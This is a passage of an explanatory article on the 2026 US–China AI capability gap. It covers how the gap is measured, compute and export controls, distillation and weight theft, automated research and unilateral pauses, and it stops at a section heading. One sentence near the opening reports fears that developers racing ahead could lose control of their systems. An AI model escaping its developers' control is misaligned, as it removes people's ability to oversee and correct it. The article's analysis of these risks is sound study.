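# Existential risks from a gap in AI capabilities between the United States and China

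## What an AI capability gap is and how large it is now

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An AI capability gap is the difference between what the two countries' best systems can do. In late 2026 the United States is ahead, and most estimates of its lead fall between about three and eight months.

Some security analysts and AI researchers believe that such a gap, or a race to open or close one, could end in a disaster from which humanity never recovers. Some of them expect the leading country to use its AI to dominate everyone else, while others expect the trailing country to attack before it falls too far behind. Others worry that hurried developers will lose control of their own systems, or that one side will gain the means to cripple the other with cyberattacks. Sceptics reply that a lead in AI would give a country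 much less power than these scenarios require. American companies lead today, but the arguments would also apply if China led.

### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months of its release. Most American frontier models are closed, meaning that customers send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the model. Chinese developers more often publish open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training, and when they are published, anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model. Many studies of the gap compare open models with closed ones. This is close to comparing China with the United States, but not identical, because Amazon publishes an open-weight model and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

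Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at a wide variety of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. Much of the worry about a gap concerns AGI and superintelligence rather than today's chatbots and coding assistants.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, for example through a tyranny that nobody could ever overturn. A cyberattack that cut off a continent's electricity for a month, or a war that killed tens of millions of people, would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. A bloodless takeover of the world by one government could be existential if no later generation could undo it. Anyone who calls an AI gap an existential risk because it might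 cause a terrible war therefore has to explain why the damage would be permanent.

### Scores, months and inputs

Researchers score AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as solving maths problems or fixing software bugs. The simplest way to measure the gap between two countries is to subtract one country's best score from the other's, usually on an index that combines many benchmarks. The research institute Epoch AI publishes one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On that index, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023.

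A gap can also be measured as a delay, by taking the trailing country's best score and finding the day a model from the leading country first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December 2026 with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

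Delays of this kind depend heavily on the day of measurement. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the delay was 64 days. It then grew by a day every day, although neither model had changed, and it will keep growing until a Chinese developer releases a better model. Rankings also depend on the date. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In the same article, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University described the gap as "narrow and fragile".

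Finally, one can compare how much each country puts into AI in chips, money and electricity, and how its companies, factories and armed forces use it. A country with the better model but few chips can run only a limited number of copies of it. A country may get more out of AI than its rival, even with a slightly worse model, if it uses that model in every factory and military headquarters.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to its capability score. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, and that Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵, or 3% as many, to train Qwen3-Max. The companies released the two models within three months of each other in 2025, and the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) differ by only two points.

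### The estimates for 2026

By some measures, the gap is now very small. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, had the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, as Business Today reported, and Stanford's researchers concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence, which sells research to investors, put the gap at 10 to 15 percent over the year before May 2026, 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave the firm's latest figure as around 3 percent, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

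The gap looks quite different when measured in months. In 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, measured the overall delay of two leading Chinese models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, had overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a shorter delay of six months.

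Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Its nearest equivalent for 2026 is a comparison of open and closed models, which found open models four months behind on average. The non-profit Mozilla estimated 4.4 months based on the length of task that a model can complete, Tom's Hardware reported in September in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

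A figure of nine months also circulated in late November, and it deserves less weight than the others. It comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, where it is a projection of what could happen if American companies manage to stop distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The article supports it with a gap of six to seven months that Epoch AI had found between open and closed models. But that result concerned cybersecurity alone, as Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, make clear. (The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar gap of four to seven months in cyber tasks.)

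Measurements of GLM-5.2 alone span most of the range, so the disagreement does not come only from comparing different models in different months. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that in June, when Bloomberg Intelligence put the national gap at 6 percent, Anthropic's best model scored about 17 percent higher than GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's tests. A Western model of the same level as GLM-5.2 was four months old. GLM-5.2 was seven months behind on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and a year behind on SimpleBench, a test of common sense. But it beat GPT-5.5, then two months old, on a new test of office work that Z.ai could not have prepared it for.

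### From months to points

Much of the contrast between "3 percent" and "seven months" is arithmetic. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and an earlier estimate was about 15. At 15 points a year, a country that is seven months behind trails by

15 × 7/12 = 8.75 points.

The top models of October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 169, according to Mantell and Stewart. The gap of 8.75 points is about 5 percent of that score. A customer might hardly notice a 5 percent difference between two products, but seven months is longer than some frontier models stay at the top.

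The percentage is also arbitrary, because the ECI has no natural zero. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. If it had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the leaders would score 69 and the same gap would be 13 percent. Such percentages cannot be compared across indices, and a low percentage alone does not show that a gap is small.

A gap measured in months is easier to interpret, but its size depends on how it is calculated. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, then among the best Chinese models, scored 145.3. The difference of 8.7 points equals seven months of progress at the usual rate. The gap can also be measured from April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 passed Qwen3-Max's score. That was five months before Alibaba released Qwen3-Max and eight and a half months before the end of the year. Estimates of five, seven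 and eight and a half months are all defensible. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, a width equal to almost eleven months of progress at the frontier.

The same difficulty affects the newer comparison of open and closed models. Epoch AI puts that gap at four months and also at 8 points, which would be more than six months at a rate of 15 points a year. It describes 8 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

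A country whose delay stays constant in months can still fall further behind in what its systems can do if progress speeds up. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind the closed frontier, and at least four. He added that this was fewer months than before, but that "the months are denser now". If progress doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, a seven-month delay would mean a gap of 17.5 points instead of 8.75.

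### Why the tests disagree

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro makes it possible to see where a gap sits. CAISI treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and it estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

On the scale that CAISI uses to report ability, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. The scores on the separate tests, in percent, were very uneven:

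| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 96 | 3 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79 | 74 | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 90 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 74 | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 46 | 33 |
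| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 44 | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71 | 32 | 39 |

The mathematics tests are saturated, meaning that the best models already answer nearly every question correctly. These tests would therefore show almost no gap even if GPT-5.5 were much better at harder mathematics. An index would put the two countries level if it used only the top rows of the table, and far apart if it used only the bottom rows. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single set of benchmarks cannot measure models across several years, because each benchmark suits the models of the period when it was designed.

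Saturation explains only part of the pattern. SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench both test software engineering, and neither is close to its ceiling, yet the gap is 7 points on the first and 34 on the second. SWE-Bench Verified is public, whereas CAISI built PortBench itself and has kept it private, so developers could not train on it. Hindustan Times reported a broader comparison by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which found Chinese models four to six months behind American ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He suspects that Chinese laboratories tailor their models to the public tests, possibly without meaning to. His comparison predates GLM-5.2, whose success at office work does not fit the pattern, but it is still a good reason to trust the longer estimates more than those based on public benchmarks.

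A change to an index can also look like a change in the capability gap. In September, Mozilla put the best open model only three points behind the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. In early November the firm rebuilt the index so that laboratories could not train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. By late November the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 points, 28 percent lower than Claude Fable 5.2's 65. On the firm's Progress Index, which keeps a constant scale, Kimi was only 8 percent lower. Tom's Hardware attributes the wider gap partly to the new tests and partly to stronger American releases, but the published scores do not show how much each contributed.

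### Unreleased models and interested parties

All of these estimates leave out models that outsiders cannot test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners two weeks before releasing it to the public, and even a delay that short matters when the whole gap is a few months. The public figures understate the American lead if American companies hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese companies do, though a secret Chinese programme would make the figures overstate it. The gap between private models may matter more for the dangers that worry security analysts, because a government could use a model that the public has never seen.

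Most publishers of these estimates have a stake in the answer. CAISI belongs to an agency whose aims include advancing "American leadership in AI". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that it found a widening gap while Artificial Analysis found a roughly constant one. However, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with models only two months old, but DeepSeek picked the benchmarks. China Daily is a state newspaper. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

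Americans can sometimes gain more from a small reported lead than from a large one, because a small lead strengthens the case against heavy regulation. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, used the success of Kimi K3 to argue that the United States could not risk slowing its developers down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

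A lead of roughly four to eight months in publicly available models is a reasonable reading of the 2026 evidence. Raschka's figure of 93 days is just below that range and is based on a single index.

### Who leads on what

The United States leads China in the quality of its best models and, by a much larger margin, in compute. In November 2025, according to Semafor's *Why Jensen Huang was right to warn about China's AI capabilities*, Goldman Sachs expected China's top technology firms to spend more than $70 billion on data centres, chips and similar infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $490 billion in planned American investment. American companies have since raised their plans. Nvidia's Rubin R200 chip is also much faster on paper than Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. Tom's Hardware lists 50 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) for the Rubin when it runs a trained model,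 and 2 for the Ascend at its fastest setting. Such peak figures exaggerate what users get in practice, but with a 25-fold difference, the real gap is probably still large.

A shortage of compute may limit China's ability to run models more than its ability to build them. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argues that a small, talented lab can reduce the compute it needs to make a frontier model "even if it can't afford to serve one" (The Decoder, *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). Chinese services do suffer interruptions and slow down when traffic is heavy.

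Private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025, more than 20 times China's disclosed total, although Stanford's researchers caution that the Chinese figure understates total investment because it leaves out state funding. China leads in research volume. According to Business Today, it accounted for 74.2 percent of AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, compared with 12.1 percent for the United States, and 17.8 percent of AI papers, compared with 7.6 percent. The United States still leads in the most prominent work, with 46 of the 100 most-cited papers to China's 41, and 50 notable models in 2025 to China's 30.

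China also installs more industrial robots than any other country and generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and adding power stations takes longer than buying chips. For now, China does not have enough of the best chips to take advantage of its electricity supply.

Deployment is harder to judge. China Daily reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to hundreds of models. It handled about 85 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) in the 30 days to early October. Several other Chinese models were in the top ten. But OpenRouter is a small part of the market. Cloutier and colleagues note that Fireworks, an American company that hosts AI models, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Closed models, most of them American, took 96 percent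 of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. China has a stronger claim to lead in deployment in factories than in software. Even at home, its developers lose time adapting models to domestic chips that run on incompatible software.

Military use is the least visible part of the comparison. Neither country publishes much about how far its armed forces have built AI into planning, targeting or cyber operations, and no public benchmark covers it. A six-month lead in public models could be a large military advantage, but that depends on how quickly the armed forces adopt them. If approving new software takes five years, the lead could make very little difference.

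## How a gap could open, widen or close

American companies have far more compute than Chinese companies, which tends to widen the gap. The American lead has nevertheless stayed within a range of months because Chinese companies learn from American models, obtain some American chips and get unusually good results from the chips they have. In the autumn of 2026, the US government restricted the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and American developers made their models harder to copy.

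### How much compute each country has

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and works with allies to keep the best chipmaking machines out of the country. A developer with fewer chips trains smaller models, or fewer of them, and has less computing power to spare for experiments that might fail.

Researchers count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips (a design from 2022) that would do the same work. These estimates all rest on data from Epoch AI:

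| Compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| World total, January 2026 | more than 15 million |
| Five American cloud companies, end of 2025 | about 10.7 million |
| All of China, end of 2025 | about 2 million |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 1.7 million |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 0.29 to 1.6 million |

The world total comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The second row applies that share to the total. The Chinese figure is also an inference. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for smuggled chips, roughly a third of China's compute. If China's other chips come to 1.3 million, the range of smuggling estimates implies a total of 1.6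 to 2.9 million.

Five American companies owned about five times as much AI compute as all of China. OpenAI alone had nearly as much as China, though it rents much of its compute from companies in that group. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training.

The evidence of chip smuggling is indirect. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

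The American lead is only a few months despite a fivefold advantage in compute. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) attributes this to efficient models, smuggled chips, rented compute and distillation. To make their models efficient, Chinese developers rely heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text. They also store parameters at lower numerical precision, so each takes up less memory. American companies use these methods too, but Chinese companies have had a stronger reason to perfect them.

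The controls have clearly reduced China's compute, but their effect on the capability gap is harder to establish because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them.

### Why few H200 chips arrived

In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, put this into effect in January. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews each licence application case by case instead of presuming it will refuse. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers, outside laboratories had to test the chips in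 the United States, and chips that passed through the country on their way to China faced a 25 percent tariff.

Between December and May, BIS licensed the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to House committee records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list these sales as "Approved, not shipped". The H200 performs about as many operations per second as the H100 and has more memory. If most of the licensed chips were H200s or something similar, delivering them all would increase China's compute by around 40 percent. All four Chinese companies that the committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

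China itself caused much of the delay. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August and added that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If six companies each received that many, they would have gained 60,000 chips in total, about 3 percent of China's compute. Beijing is reluctant to depend on American technology and wants its companies to run models on Chinese processors, though the companies want more Nvidia chips.

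Two anonymous sources also told CNA that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, a figure that is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia put its licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended in October, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. A year ago, an eight-chip H200 server sold for about $300,000 on China's unofficial market, or about $37,500 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips. Buyers would have had to get most of the 600,000 in other quarters or from other sellers.

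Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason. The RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that the export rules permit, may matter more. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over 3 million of them, at a combined list price above $35 billion. That is about half of what Goldman Sachs expected China's top technology firms to spend on AI infrastructure in all of 2026.

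### The crackdown on rented chips

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time in a data centre abroad. Chinese firms dominate the rental market in South-East Asia, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

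The United States closed off this route in stages. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters to seek licences for advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies, even outside China, but let existing data centres keep operating. In November it added a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls through remote computing in third countries (BIS, 2026).

The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 rates about 15,800,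 so the threshold is about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of the compute of a leading American developer. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

Chinese companies would lose about a quarter of the compute they use if the rule removed all the compute they rent, assuming the Institute for Progress is right. There are early signs of an effect. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported that Z.ai had delayed releases because it lacked advanced chips. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* cites a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips had begun refusing to supply cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese customers. Rental prices for Nvidia's B300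 chip fell by about 7 percent in a month as Asian data centres looked for other customers.

The loss could be worse for the best Chinese developers than for the rest. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a post on X, based on his own research, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These chips are newer than the H200 and still barred from export to China.

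The rule still has loopholes. Chinese companies can lease data centres inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*, and analysts in the article also found drafting errors in the rule. Developers take months to train and test a model, so the rule's effect on Chinese capabilities will be hard to see until well into 2027.

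### China's own chips

Chan expects Huawei to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, plans to deliver 500,000 AI chips. The closely related Ascend 950DT can perform about a quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly half as many as an H100. If the 950PR is similar, Huawei's 750,000 chips would have the computing power of about 375,000 H100s, less than a quarter of what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

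China's main obstacle is manufacturing. Its factories cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so they have to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment. This raises costs and ruins more chips. Even so, they aim to increase output of advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) from 20,000 to 100,000 a year within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, although Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

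American export controls helped create China's AI chip industry. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of it. Chan concludes that the controls slow China in the near term and may speed up its chip development later. The near-term effect is better supported. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, so some of the industry's growth would have happened without the controls, and its best chips remain far behind Nvidia's.

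### Distillation

Distillation lets a trailing developer benefit from the leader's compute without owning it. The developer sends a stronger model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The answers are more useful if they include the stronger model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer, because the developer's model can then learn how to work through a problem as well as what to conclude. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. American companies object when others distil their models in bulk through fake accounts, in breach of their terms of use.

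In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and in April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated the accusation. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies described distillation as a core part of the companies' strategy and said it had narrowed the gap and saved them research and compute costs.

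SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence. The agencies said Chinese companies bought access through "transfer stations", grey-market services that resell American models cheaply and hide who is using them. MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. DeepSeek prompted models to write out their reasoning step by step, although the models' developers restrict access to that reasoning. Z.ai collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

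Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation. The advisory makes a good case that copying took place, but a weaker case that copying explains China's progress. It says DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of its V3 and R1 models, but many of the American models it lists, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after the first versions of V3 and R1, so they can have helped only with later versions. It also says Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so Moonshot probably had only a few weeks to use it. The agencies believe the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but offered no direct evidence that it directed them.

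Chan, who considers the campaigns serious, told Congress that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese companies have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. Kratsios also conceded that the copies do not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A company that relied on distillation alone could stay close behind the models it copied, and perhaps combine the strengths of several, but would struggle to overtake them.

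American developers have since made copying harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and companies increasingly hide their models' chains of thought, which is reportedly now a problem for DeepSeek. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, the three agencies also recommended that companies secretly give suspected distillers worse answers and share intelligence about them. But a distiller can look much like a large, legitimate customer, so a company that guesses wrong will give bad answers to a paying customer. If the defences work, the gap should widen, though nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much.

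If China took the lead, American companies could distil Chinese models in the same way. This would be easier as long as the best Chinese models had open weights, because an American company could download a model and run it on its own computers, where no one could cut off the company's access.

### Theft of weights and research secrets

If the trailing country stole the weights of the leading country's best model, a single successful break-in would give it all of that model's abilities and close the gap at once. The gap would then start to reopen, because the weights do not include instructions for building the next model. If the trailing country learned nothing else from the stolen model, it would be six months behind again after six months.

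The trailing country would also have to run the stolen model. With a fifth of the compute, China could run far fewer copies than the American cloud companies. This might not matter for a single cyber operation, but it would matter a great deal for transforming an economy or automating AI research on a large scale.

Stolen research secrets may be more valuable in the long run. A better training method can fit in a short document or in the memory of an engineer who changes jobs, and it would improve every later model. It would most help a country that already had good researchers but too few chips.

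Public evidence of theft is weaker than evidence of distillation. The September advisory accused Chinese companies of harvesting the outputs of American models, which does not require access to the weights. Successful thieves and the companies they steal from both have strong reasons to keep quiet, so a lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

The United States has also loosened one of its rules on exporting AI model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export classification for the weights of some AI models. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the regulation containing that classification, and BIS formally removed the classification in November 2026.

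### Automated AI research

AI systems already write much of the code that their developers use. If they could do most of the work of improving AI, the leading country might use its systems to build even better ones, and a small lead might become a large one.

The effect is easiest to see in the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Suppose that this length doubles every four months and that the trailing country is eight months behind. Then the leader is ahead by a factor of

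2^(delay ÷ doubling time) = 2^(8/4) = 4.

Suppose one country trails the other by eight months, and the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months in both. If the trailing country's best system can do a day's work, the leader's can do four days' work. If the length instead doubles every two months, the leader's system can do tasks 2^(8/2) = 16 times as long, which is more than three working weeks of work. The delay is the same, but the leader can give its AI whole projects that the follower's system could not finish.

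If only the leader speeds up, from four months per doubling to two, its advantage keeps growing:

| Months since the leader sped up | Ratio of task lengths | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 12 | 32 | 10 |
| 24 | 256 | 16 |

For the first eight months the delay does not change, because the trailing country is still passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up. The ratio quadruples over the same period, so a government that tracked only the delay would notice the leader's speedup late.

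These figures show what would follow if the pace doubled, but they are not evidence that it will. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration, the speed-up the example assumes. Cunningham and colleagues found the same month that the feedback loops in AI research were weak.

The size of the leader's advantage depends heavily on how much each improvement in AI research contributes to the next. If each improvement led to another half as large, the total would never exceed twice the first, so the leader would gain only a limited advantage. If each led to a slightly larger one, the total would keep growing until something else ran short. The September findings favour the first case for now. They don't rule out a later change, since AI systems that can do a whole research project might speed up research much more than systems that help with parts of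 it.

Compute is one of the things that could run short, because automated researchers run on chips and need more chips to test their ideas. This would make America's advantage in compute more important than it is today. But the trailing country could learn from the leader's published results and products, and it could start automating its own research as soon as its models were good enough. An eight-month gap could become a runaway lead only if the decisive part of the speed-up happened within about eight months, or if the leader kept its advances secret.

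### Models withheld from release

Secrecy is easier if a company does not release its best models. Suppose that American companies use a new model internally for four months before releasing it, and Chinese companies for one month. If the public gap is six months, the real gap is

6 + (4 − 1) = 9 months.

Withholding a model can also widen the real gap, because Chinese developers need to query a model to distil it. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which suggests that copying can begin almost as soon as a model is public. A company that kept its best system for its own research could keep improving it without giving competitors anything new to study.

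Companies lose sales while they keep a model secret, and they usually don't do so for long because rivals release their own models and investors and customers want to see results. A government could change those incentives by buying exclusive access to a model or by forbidding its release. There is good evidence that developers hold models back for a time, but too little to say whether American companies do so for longer than Chinese ones. A shortage of chips would limit the size of any secret Chinese programme but would not make one impossible.

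### A pause by one side only

If every leading American company stopped improving its models for three months while Chinese companies continued at their usual pace, a six-month American lead would shrink to three months. If only Chinese companies paused, the lead would grow by a month for every month of the pause.

A real pause would probably have less effect than this. A pause at one American company barely changes the national lead if another company is close behind. A company that stops training its largest model may also continue its research and make up some of the lost time when training resumes. Chinese developers who depend on distillation would have no new American models to learn from, and would probably slow down as they approached the frontier. But a country that paused for a long time could lose researchers and investment, and that loss would outlast the pause.

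Some American developers paused parts of their work in 2026 for safety reasons. The pauses lasted weeks, but estimates of the gap are uncertain by months, so they cannot show how much the pauses changed it. Each government still has a reason to refuse to pause alone, because the other country could gain ground during the pause.

### How China could take the lead

China could overtake the United States by building better models or by getting more out of slightly worse ones. Chan thinks Chinese policy aims mostly at the second. In his account, Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, including in manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services, and are not trying to reach AGI. The government set out this approach in its 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan and its more recent "AI Plus" initiative. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba,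 do talk about trying to achieve AGI. Official plans also would not reveal a secret state programme, so Chan's reading is better evidence of what China is spending its money on than of what its leaders ultimately want.

#### Faster deployment

Open weights help Chinese companies spread their models, because users don't have to pay the developer. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and developers base more new models on Chinese models than on American ones. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Widespread use would give China influence over technical standards and might make Chinese factories and public services more productive than American ones.

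Deploying its models is a slow way for China to take the lead in AI capabilities. It would bring in less money than American companies earn from their closed models, and those companies can spend their earnings on the next generation. The United States could also restrict Chinese models at home, as American policymakers have discussed since Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

#### Robotics

Robots may be China's best opportunity to turn deployment into better AI. Language models can learn from existing text, but robots need examples of physical movement, which are scarce. Chinese local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators guide robots through tasks to record training data. The robot maker Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. China can also draw on its suppliers of batteries, sensors and electric vehicles. AI for machines that act in the physical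 world is a main target of a new $138 billion national investment fund.

American companies are still strong in robotics software. Chan describes Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in autonomous driving, and Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence as pioneers of general models for controlling robots. China's advantage is in making robots cheaply and in large numbers. This advantage would matter most if robots in use produced data that nobody could get any other way, or if the outcome of a war depended on which side could build more robots.

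#### Cheap power

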